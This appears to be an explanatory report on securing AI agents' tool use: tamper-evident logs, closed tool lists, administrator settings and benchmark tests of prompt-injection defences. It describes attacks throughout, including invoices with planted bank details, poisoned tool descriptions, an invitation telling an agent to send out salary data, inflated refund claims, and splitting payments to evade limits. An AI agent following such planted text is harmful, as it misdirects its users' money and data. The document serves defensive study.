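Suppose a clerk who stole £300 changes entry 2 to £650 to cover the loss. The entry's fingerprint becomes 250, because 800 × 7 + 650 is 6,250. Entry 3 still contains 950, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. The clerk could replace the 950 in entry 3 with 250, but then the fingerprint of entry 3 changes from 710 to 810. In a longer log he would have to redo every later entry too.

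A computer can do that in moments, producing a forged log with no internal contradictions. The forgery can be detected only if somebody kept a copy of the original final fingerprint, 710, where the clerk couldn't reach it. A hash chain therefore reduces protecting a whole log to protecting one short value. The toy rule is far too weak for real use, because it would miss a change from £350 to £1,350.

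Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991, for a service that would certify the dates of digital documents. Each certificate depended on earlier ones, so even the service couldn't easily backdate a document. In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey applied hash chains to audit logs on machines that an attacker might later take over.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow. To confirm that the timber payment is in a log of a million entries, an auditor would have to follow the links from that payment to the final fingerprint. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter.

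In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry, then one for the pair A and B and one for the pair C and D, and finally one for the two pairs together, called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the firm gives the auditor entry C, the fingerprint of D and the fingerprint of the pair A and B. She computes C's fingerprint, combines it with D's to get the fingerprint of the pair C and D, and combines that with the fingerprint of the pair A and B to get the root. She then compares this root with a copy she already trusts. If they match, C was in the log when the software computed the root.

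Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of every entry's fingerprint would take about 33.6 million bytes. The auditor also doesn't have to see any of the firm's other payments.

Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to use such trees for logs that keep growing, including short proofs that a newer version still contains everything in an older one. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013, put the idea into wide use. It keeps public logs of the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity, so a bank can search them for certificates issued in its name without its permission. The trees make the logs hard to falsify, but someone still has to search them to find unauthorised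 certificates.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026) combines these methods for tool calls. It intercepts each call and encodes it in a fixed format, so that the same event always produces the same fingerprint. It adds the event to a hash chain, and after every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree and links the new root to the previous one. It then publishes the linked root, which is 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation can easily rewrite. It stores the contents of the calls separately and can encrypt each event's contents with a different key, so the operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

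The researchers generated artificial logs of 10,000 events and tampered with them at ten positions. They added the protections one at a time to see which attacks each would detect.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
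| Show different logs to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain scored 90% because it missed one position in ten, the last entry, whose fingerprint was not in any later entry. The last row covers an operator who keeps two logs, each consistent with itself, and shows one to a customer and the other to a regulator. The customer and the regulator can discover this only by comparing each log with a root that both can see. With so few positions and a single run, these percentages mainly confirm that the software works as expected mathematically. They don't measure how often it would catch real intruders, who might choose a different attack.

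The protection typically added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. (The paper's abstract presents the full system's totals as the amounts added.) About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the software had to prepare and sign a root for publication, but a working system could do this in the background. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

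Publishing roots more often costs more but gives an intruder less time to rewrite recent log entries. With one event per second and a root published every 100 events, an entry can stay unprotected for up to 100 seconds.

Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that match. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared the log with plain text files, not with a commercial audit product.

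Most firms won't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is justified when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. The furniture maker could email each day's final fingerprint to its outside accountant. The paper doesn't test such alternatives, so it doesn't show how much better a blockchain is in practice.

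### False entries and missing entries

All of this shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, and the entry could have been false from the start. An intruder who controls the enforcement point can add entries for payments that never happened, and the hash chain will preserve them like any others. Schneier and Kelsey accepted this limit in 1999, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose system protects entries written before the intrusion but not those added afterwards.

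Entries can also be false without any attack. IETF's *Authority Introduction* (2026) notes that a signature authenticates who made a statement but not whether the statement is true. Suppose R. Okafor left her job as accounts manager at 9:00, but the staff directory only updates overnight. A signed entry from 10:09 that describes her as the accounts manager would have a valid signature but be wrong. The draft therefore requires systems to distinguish the time when an authority took effect from other times, such as when they consulted the source.

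A missing entry is harder to notice than a false one. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, because the recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. If an employee gives the agent a second route to the bank, payments made through that route will be missing from the log even though the log is intact.

Consecutive entry numbers help with part of this problem, since a jump from 20416 to 20418 shows that an entry is missing. But a reader can't use them to detect an action that never received a number, or to tell that someone has cut off the end of the log, because a log that stops at 20400 looks just like one from earlier in the day. IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026) describes the same weakness in sets of signed receipts. A shortened set still passes its internal checks, and detecting the cut requires a quantity from outside the file. The outside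 accountant could hold that quantity if the firm sends her the latest entry number along with each day's fingerprint.

The best check on completeness is to compare the log with records that the tool's owner keeps. The furniture maker's clerk can match each bank statement against the log by confirmation number. A payment in both is probably fine. One that appears only in the log may have failed or may still be in progress. If a payment appears only on the statement, money moved without passing the enforcement point. The clerk would still need to find out why, since the finance director might have paid a bill by hand. The IETF draft likewise forbids presenting activity that has no receipt as proof of intent or of a breach.

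This comparison only works if the tool's owner keeps independent records. A bank does, but when an agent deletes a file on the firm's own computer, there may be no second record unless the firm keeps one. The researchers in the module-shadowing tests used file-system logs for this purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future work use special hardware to prove to outsiders that an unmodified enforcement point was running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but a stolen hardware key could defeat this protection.

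### Recording the people as well as the software

Even a complete and accurate log of tool calls might not show an investigator why something went wrong if the fault lay in how the agent and the people around it worked together. For example, a clerk may have thought the agent was comparing account numbers, while a manager thought the clerk was comparing them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Article 12 is the logging rule in the European Union's AI law. The paper proposes a minimum record with six headings and illustrates it with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong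 advice from its chatbot. The table applies the headings to the invoice agent; the examples and the judgements in the last column are not from the proposal.

| Heading | Example | Can software record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of authority | The clerk hands over the invoices, and the agent returns a disputed one | Yes |
| Declared and observed role | The firm set the agent up to prepare payments, but staff rely on it to check them | Only by studying many sessions |
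| Oversight checkpoints | The manager receives an approval prompt and opens the matching order | Yes, but not whether she understood it |
| Repair of misunderstandings | The clerk tells the agent that it misread an invoice number | Partly, through cancelled or repeated calls |
| Signs of shared understanding | The agent restates the task and the clerk confirms it | Partly, since people often agree without reading |
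| Owner of the final decision | The accounts manager answers for the payment | Yes, if the firm names the owner in advance |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines two public databases of AI incidents and finds that neither records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without those facts, it is hard to learn from one incident how to prevent the next. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary logs list events in chronological order but don't organise them around what the user delegated, so the user has to reconstruct the context.

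It is less clear that the proposed record would fix this, because the hiring process is invented, *Moffatt* is a single case, and neither tests whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra fields. The checkpoint field could even mislead them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents, and many ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A log of those sessions would still have shown plenty of oversight. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) warns against reducing such a series of actions to a label like "verified", which hides how the person carried out the check. It is better to record what the manager saw, what she opened and how long she took, and let whoever reviews the log judge the check.

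The headings for changes of authority, checkpoints and a named owner seem worth adopting now, because software can fill them in from plain events. They need only a few more fields, and most are already in the entry for the timber payment. Filling in the headings for roles and shared understanding requires interpreting a conversation. If a language model does this, the log will contain another model's interpretations alongside the events, and should label them as such.

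Adding even a person's name to a log can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging system partly to meet the European rules. The log recorded which customer organisation used the AI system, but not who checked the result. Recording that person would have required the company to change its logins and logging, and might have created a new conflict with data privacy.

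## How does a closed list of tools work?

The finance director could write down the names of her three approved tools in a minute. To make sure the invoice agent can use only those tools, the firm also has to find out what each tool does, notice if it changes, link it to one agent and check every call.

### From review to refusal

Someone should review each tool before any agent can see it. For the payment tool, the reviewer would check who publishes it, what its code can do and what description the model will read. The model uses this description to decide when to use the tool. A malicious author can hide instructions in it, such as an instruction to send the contents of the inbox with every call. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-description poisoning and consider it similar to prompt injection. Even a description without hidden instructions can mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate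 and its partner agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. They also warn about malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones.

The firm then records exactly which tool it approved. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying the approval to the tool's identity, its version, the registry it came from and a hash of its schema (the formal description of what the tool does and which arguments it accepts). If any of these changes, someone must review the tool again.

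Next, the firm assigns the tool to named agents. It gives the payment tool to the invoice agent but not to an agent that orders timber. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that an agent that reads outside documents can't also move money. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, because they could then give themselves tools the firm hasn't assigned them.

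Each agent also needs a credential to prove which agent it is and which task it is working on. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a thief who copies one during Monday's invoice run can't use it on Tuesday. Most credentials expire after a set time, however, and Surapani and colleagues point out that this may not match when the task ends. If the clerk cancels the run after ten minutes, a one-hour credential stays valid for another fifty. The enforcement point should therefore also check that the task is still open.

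The list alone doesn't control how the agent uses the payment tool, so the policy also needs limits on arguments, such as payees and amounts. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the software convert each argument to a standard form before checking its type and range, so that spaces in an account number don't affect the comparison. They also suggest that an email tool distinguish drafting from sending, and emails to colleagues from emails to outsiders.

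### A sample policy

The furniture maker's policy might look like this, with invented version numbers and shortened fingerprints:

```
PAYMENTS POLICY, VERSION 12
Agent:  invoice agent 3.2
Tools:  read invoices      version 2.1   fingerprint 9c41
        look up orders     version 1.4   fingerprint 07be
        request payment    version 1.8   fingerprint e25a

For each call:
1. If the credential has expired or the task has closed, REFUSE.
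2. If the tool is not listed for this agent, REFUSE.
3. If the tool's fingerprint differs from the list, REFUSE.
4. If an argument is missing, extra or of the wrong type, REFUSE.
5. If the tool is "request payment":
   a. if the account is not the payee's account in the
      supplier file, REFUSE;
   b. if the amount is not between £0.01 and £10,000, REFUSE;
   c. if the amount is above £1,000, HOLD for the accounts manager.
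6. Otherwise, ALLOW.

If any check cannot finish, REFUSE.
```

Suppose the agent requests a £350 payment to the varnish supplier. The task is open, the tool is on the list and its fingerprint matches. The call has the right arguments, the account is the one in the supplier file, and the amount is below both limits. The enforcement point reaches line 6 and sends the payment without asking anyone.

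The next invoice, for £900, appears to come from the timber supplier and contains the fraudster's planted line about new bank details. The model acts on that line and requests a £900 payment to the timber supplier at the new account. The call passes lines 1 to 4 but fails at line 5a, because the supplier file has a different account number. The enforcement point refuses the call and logs the reason. If the policy had checked only the tool's name and the amount, the fraud would have succeeded, because £900 is below the threshold for a manager's approval.

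These checks don't use a language model, so the same call gets the same answer as long as the list, the supplier file and the task's status stay the same. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a published specification of this kind, the Open Agent Passport, which comes from Uchibeke's own company. An agent's "passport" lists what it may do and within what limits. The software checks the passport before each call and refuses the call if it can't find a valid passport or a policy for the action. Each refusal includes a reason, so the agent can tell the user, for instance, that the recipient isn't on the approved list. This helps honest users, but a hijacked agent that learns a payment was too large could try two smaller ones.

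The sample passport has limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day, but the sample refund policy enforces only the per-payment limit. To enforce the daily limit, the software would have to keep a running total, and the paper's formal description of a rule excludes outside state of this kind. The specification also allows a call to be escalated to a person, but the reference software did not yet implement this in March 2026. A buyer would do well to test each limit, because a field in a policy file may have no effect.

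### Deny lists and software allow-listing

A deny list takes less work to maintain than a closed list and never blocks a useful new tool, but it permits any dangerous tool that nobody has listed, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder described. Security staff have faced the same choice with ordinary programs for decades. Antivirus software traditionally works from a deny list of known malicious code. The alternative is to let a computer run only the programs on an approved list. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-167, says this can be significantly more effective against unknown malware, partly because attackers increasingly customise their code for each target.

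The guide also describes a "graylist" of programs that nobody has yet classified as safe or malicious. The software might ask the user about such a program or notify an administrator. A strictly closed list blocks it until someone has reviewed it.

Much of the guide covers how to recognise an approved program, a problem that also arises with tools. A filename or file size is weak evidence because an attacker can give a malicious file the same name and size. A publisher's digital signature is stronger, but a list that relies on it alone also admits the publisher's old versions with known flaws. A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, but it changes with every update. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a combination of signature and hash generally the most accurate, but warn that it can be a significant burden to maintain.

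They also distinguish two modes for the software. Audit mode lets unlisted programs run and logs them, while enforcement mode blocks them. They strongly recommend starting in audit mode to find legitimate programs missing from the list. The furniture maker could do the same with its agent, but it should use a test account at the bank, because audit mode would let a fraudulent payment through.

The analogy with software allow-listing is limited because allow-listing mostly controls whether a program may start, and the user then decides what to do with it. With an agent, the model makes those decisions too, so the enforcement point also has to check how the agent uses an approved tool.

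### When the list is closed only in name

If the list includes a command line, it also allows any program the agent can write. Software allow-listing has the same gap. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some products can't approve individual scripts and can only permit or block a whole scripting language, so a firm that needs one script has to allow every script in that language.

The most reliable remedy is to replace the general-purpose tool with narrow ones, such as a tool that runs the firm's backup script and accepts no other command. Someone then has to write and maintain each tool, and the agent will fail at any job that nobody foresaw. The alternative is to keep the command line but run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. This preserves more flexibility, but Surapani and colleagues point out that while a sandbox may stop a command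 that deletes every file, it can't be used to determine whether the user's task authorised an email.

Permitted tools can also combine to produce effects that nobody approved. Suppose the firm gives the invoice agent a fourth tool, for correcting suppliers' details. The agent can now follow the planted line by changing the bank account in the supplier file and then paying the new account. The policy permits both calls, and the check at line 5a no longer gives any protection, because the agent can edit the supplier file that the check relies on.

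Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then to send an email. The enforcement point blocks both calls because the task only gave the agent permission to read the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text. It doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack. The example is constructed, so it shows how the rule would work but not how reliably software could apply it.

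The check is hard to place. Software next to the model can read the proposed recipient, but may not have a record of where the request came from. The email service receives a valid credential and an outside address, as it would for a legitimate email. Only the software that coordinates the whole task can connect the email to the invitation, but an agent might bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places, which means more software to maintain and more ways to block legitimate work. They also list tracking untrusted content through summaries as an open research problem.

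An easier remedy is to avoid giving one agent two tools that are dangerous together. The furniture maker could give the tool for correcting suppliers' details to a different agent, or to a person, though updating the details would then take longer when a supplier really does change banks.

A tool can also change after the review. Li and colleagues list updates that alter a tool's behaviour in an attacker's favour as one of the risks of extensible agents. Version fixing prevents this for a program on the firm's own computer, because the altered program has a different fingerprint. But many tools run on someone else's server. The firm can fingerprint only the description it receives, and the server's owner can rewrite the code without changing that description. For these tools the firm can only repeat its tests periodically, compare results with independent records such as bank statements,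 or run its own copy of the server.

Even when version fixing works, it blocks security updates as well as malicious ones. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, if a firm installs updates quickly, the list may treat the updated software as unknown and stop it from running. Many products let administrators name "trusted updaters", whose changes go onto the list automatically. This removes the delay, but an attacker who compromises an updater can add programs to the list.

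Finally, software may check a permission once and reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over an outside scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent keeps relying on the stored permissions, so the attacker can reach customers' account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

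The remedy is to check every call against the current list and the current state of the task. Uchibeke measured a median time of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 decisions, which is negligible for a payment but would add almost a minute to a task with a thousand file reads. The larger drawback is that the agents depend on the service that makes the decisions. If it fails and the system refuses every call by default, as it should for payments, all the agents stop working until someone repairs the service.

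### Who may add a tool?

The scheme is weakest when an administrator can add any tool alone, in a hurry, at a colleague's request. The person who wants the tool can explain why the task needs it, but someone else should approve it. At the furniture maker, the accounts manager could make the request, a technician could review the tool, and the finance director could approve anything that can move money. Removing a tool should be easier, and any of the three should be able to do it at once, because a mistaken removal only delays some work.

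The evidence needed to approve a tool should depend on what the tool can do. For a tool that reads public exchange rates, checking its publisher and description may be enough. For a payment tool, reviewers should examine the code, try the tool with a test account and attempt to exceed its limits. A listing in a public directory is weak evidence that a tool is safe. The AI company Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it doesn't security-audit or manage any of the tool servers, according to its *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Uchibeke cites Cisco research that found more than 824 malicious add-ons in the registry for OpenClaw, about a fifth of the total.

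Approval needs to be quick because employees find ways around a slow process. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that if a control is easy to bypass, some users will do so to run unauthorised software. They advise organisations to plan for dedicated staff, urgent manual changes and a waiver process for unusual cases. Their guide gives no target time, but a firm could reasonably promise an answer within a day for tools that only read public data and take a week over a payment tool. A very small firm may not have anyone to do this work, and Sedgewick and colleagues consider allow-listing generally infeasible on home and small-office computers without central management.

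### Does a fixed list defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use agents because they can work out how to do a job. If an administrator has to foresee every tool the job will need, the firm might as well write an ordinary program. Experience with software allow-listing gives this objection some support. Sedgewick and colleagues found allow-listing most practical where computers have a consistent set of programs, and said that it could be prohibitively difficult to maintain on phones, where applications change constantly.

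One reply is to write a separate list for each task. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent gets a flight-search tool and a payment tool, with permission to spend up to $1,500 on that trip. It finds a flight for $847 and can pay for it, but it can't buy a ticket to another city or keep the payment tool for the next task. It is difficult to turn the user's sentence into limits that software can check, and no standard method exists. A language model could do it, ideally before the agent reads anything from outside, so that a planted instruction can't widen the list, but the model might still misunderstand what the user wanted.

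Another reply is to use temporary grants, where the agent starts with few permissions and asks for more when a step requires them. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software can request a wider permission when a server rejects a call because the current one is too narrow. The firm doesn't have to foresee every permission the agent will need, but somebody has to decide on each request, which can mean a lot of approval prompts.

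The third reply is to allow a wide range of tools inside an isolated environment and control what crosses its boundary. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its own staff to run Codex, its coding agent, inside a sandbox. The network policy permits expected destinations, blocks forbidden ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Inside the sandbox, Codex can do routine work without constant interruption. But isolation helps only when most of the work can happen inside the boundary. An agent can write and test a program there and have a person inspect the result before release, but it can't pay a supplier without affecting the outside world. Private data can also leak through a permitted website that accepts uploads.

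The strength of the objection therefore depends on the agent's job. It is weak for the invoice agent, which uses the same three tools every week, and stronger for coding and research, where isolation is probably the best answer. The hardest case is a personal assistant that handles someone's email, travel and money, because it needs many tools and most of its useful actions affect other people. A task-specific list with temporary permissions seems the best available compromise there, although it will sometimes make the assistant slow and annoying.

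### Administrators' controls in current products

Makers of coding agents now document several degrees of restriction. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can connect it to any tool server. An administrator can change this, and Anthropic describes options that include the following:

| Setting | What users can connect |
|---|---|
| Fixed deployment | Only the servers that the administrator supplies |
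| Approved catalogue | Any server on the administrator's list |
| Soft allow list | Any server on the list, plus any that users add to it in their own settings |
| Deny list only | Anything except the servers that the administrator has blocked |
| No restrictions | Anything |

The fixed deployment and the approved catalogue are closed lists. Users can extend the soft allow list, so it isn't closed, despite its name. Under a fixed deployment, users can block a supplied server for themselves but can't add any. The fixed deployment doesn't cover servers that the surrounding application registers itself, or the connectors in the desktop app's own sessions, which administrators control through separate organisation settings.

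An administrator sets up a fixed deployment by placing a file in a protected folder on each computer. Administrators can also send out other settings centrally. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, only an Owner or Primary Owner can manage these settings, which apply to everyone in the organisation and can't yet vary by group. This makes it hard to give the accounts department a tool that the workshop shouldn't have, though a firm can install a different file on each group's computers.

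Server lists control only which servers load. Claude Code uses permission rules to control what the agent does with them. A sample policy from Anthropic blocks the agent from reading files that commonly hold passwords, and disables both the mode that bypasses permission checks and any permission rules users write themselves. Limits on payees and amounts need a further check before each call. According to Uchibeke, the Open Agent Passport can run this check in products including Claude Code.

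Codex has a similar division between defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that if an administrator sets up a list of tool servers, Codex enables a server only when both its name and its identity match an approved entry. Checking the name alone would be weaker, because anyone can copy a name. For network access, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes rules that start from a list of permitted web domains. An entry can cover a single host or, with a wildcard, all of a site's subdomains. A wildcard is more convenient but admits addresses that nobody has reviewed individually. Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor, and its *MCP Server Controls* describes options to approve particular local servers and to block employees' personal remote ones.

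An update to the enforcement software can change what a list blocks. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, every server in a fixed deployment also had to pass the administrator's allow list, if there was one. Some administrators may have used the allow list to switch off servers that were still in the deployment file. From that version on, the allow list no longer applies to most of those servers, so they start loading again without a prompt or notice. Anthropic advises administrators to block them explicitly before users upgrade. A firm that fixes the versions of its tools should therefore also fix the version of the software that checks them, and test after each update that a forbidden call still fails.

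## How well do tool limits and log review work in tests?

Researchers have tested both tool limits and log review, mostly by letting agents work in simulated offices, banks and shops while an attacker tries to misdirect them. The results depend heavily on the test. A system called Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its designers' experiment, but only from 17.0% to 15.4% in another group's.

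### How the tests are scored

AgentDojo, a commonly used test, gives an agent everyday jobs in four simulated settings: a bank, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and an office with email, calendars and files. To simulate an attack, the researchers plant an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agent Security Bench (ASB) runs similar tests across ten kinds of work.

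Most papers report an attack success rate and a utility score. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of ordinary jobs the agent completes, with or without an attack under way.

An attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Suppose the furniture maker tests its invoice agent on 100 ordinary invoices and 100 that contain a planted line. With no rules, the agent pays 95 of the ordinary invoices correctly and falls for 20 of the planted lines. The firm then switches the agent off for 80% of invoices, chosen at random. The attack success rate drops from 20% to about 4%, but only because the agent handles fewer invoices. It now pays only about 19 of the 100 ordinary invoices correctly.

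As a rough yardstick, a defence should stop a larger share of attacks than switching the agent off at random would for the same loss of ordinary work.

### Progent: rules on each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules that a language model writes for each task. The rules list the permitted tools and restrict their arguments, and software blocks any call that no rule allows.

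In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

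The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, which gives an attacker a chance to influence them. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but someone has to approve any that widen them.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 1.0% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without a defence. In ASB, the rate was 3.9%, compared with 70.3%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many jobs as it did without the defence. In these tests, they automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user.

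They left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could simply change it, and that a person would be fooled too. That argument is reasonable, but leaving these attacks out removes a kind of attack that tool limits can hardly stop, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

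A much simpler scheme provides a good part of the benefit on this test. A model reads the user's request and removes the tools the request doesn't need, without limiting the arguments of those that remain. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the published results for 76 AgentDojo tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5% with this filter, compared with 40.2% when the software only marks outside text with delimiters. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary jobs with the filter and 67.1% with no defence, so the filter caused no measurable loss. A classifier that looks for planted instructions had a similar attack success rate of 7.9%, but the agent completed only 42.1% of ordinary jobs with it.

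*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently retested Progent on AgentDojo against an attacker who revises the planted text after learning whether it worked. With the small model GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. The text filter PIGuard, which had blocked all the benchmark's fixed attacks, let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Progent reduced utility by up to 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that limits on calls resist these attacks better than text filters do when the attacker wants the agent to do something unrelated to its job.

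Part of that protection comes from blocking legitimate work. Some AgentDojo users leave the choice of action entirely to the agent, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these tasks on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precise requests. With Progent, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every group. But Ma and colleagues explain that for many of the vaguest requests, the generated rules allow only tools that read data. These rules prevent the agent from following the attacker's instruction, but also from doing most of the user's to-do list.

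### CaMeL: keeping the plan apart from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). A second model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier file and request the payment, and a line planted in the invoice can't add a step.

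The line might still change a value, such as the amount. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and checks the labels at every tool call. A rule could require the account number to come from the supplier file, even if the invoice lists a different one.

Researchers agree that CaMeL stops attacks, but their estimates of how much it reduces utility differ widely. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the AgentDojo results show that CaMeL is much more secure than tool filtering, with a comparatively modest loss of utility. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it had the largest loss of utility on four of their five models. In another test, described below, it completed only 13.3% of ordinary jobs.

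### A contest to rob a payment agent

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into sending them money. In this game, unlike AgentDojo, the attackers spoke to the agent directly. The game had five levels, and Uchibeke compares the easiest with the hardest:

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any payee, high limits | Very strict |
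| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

At the game's easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts. The enforcement point allowed 581 of the 586 attempts that reached it. Seven of the wins came before the software was fully connected. At the hardest level, players persuaded the model to request transfers, but the enforcement point refused every request that reached it, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

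The zero is much weaker evidence than it looks. Uchibeke describes the strict policy once as "zero capabilities, $0 limit" and elsewhere as permitting transfers to approved recipients within a limit. If the first description is right, the agent couldn't have paid anyone, and the policy was an extreme version of the furniture maker's off switch. The refusals fit that description fairly well, because 1,453 of the 2,419 across the whole game were for a capability the agent didn't have. The game included no honest customers with real payments to make, so it couldn't settle the question by measuring how many legitimate payments the policy allowed. Players also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that sells the software.

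### When the attack uses a permitted tool

The most informative comparison so far is *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), which uses 90 cases where planted text corrupts the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, an online marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer claims in the submitted evidence that the correct refund is $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it uses the right tool and refunds the right customer, but sends the wrong amount.

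The researchers, mostly at Amazon, tested five models with no defence and with each of seven defences. They put every combination through 90 clean runs and 1,433 attacked ones. The table shows averages over the five models for some of the defences. The last column applies the yardstick above and is not from the paper. It gives the attack success rate if the agent were instead switched off at random often enough to cause the same loss of completed jobs.

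| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary jobs completed | Attacks that would succeed with random switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% | 17.0% |
| Remove suspected manipulation before the model reads it (part of a system called DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% | 17.0% |
| Require evidence for each change (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% | 14.1% |
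| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

With CaMeL, the agent completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks, about 14% of the 95.3% it completed without CaMeL. Randomly switching the agent off often enough to cause the same drop would have cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 2.4%. CaMeL did better than that, but most of its apparent protection could have come from the agent rarely finishing anything. Progent did slightly worse than random switching off. The comparison is crude because it assumes that switching off would affect attacked and ordinary runs equally.

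In the runs that the researchers examined in detail, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 harmful calls that two models made. The logs show that all 8 failed a check on their arguments. The list of permitted tools blocked none, because the attacker needed only tools that were already on it.

Rules can still stop such attacks. A rule that compares the refund with the order record would catch the inflated claim, just as the furniture maker's policy catches a changed bank account by checking the supplier file. Progent's generated rules often lacked such a check. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues recommend accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. CaMeL comes close to this, and the researchers wrote its policies and trust labels for their own cases. Its low completion rate may partly reflect those choices, or the jobs' need for values that the agent can only find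 by reading. Either way, the result shows that the recommendation is hard to apply without blocking legitimate work.

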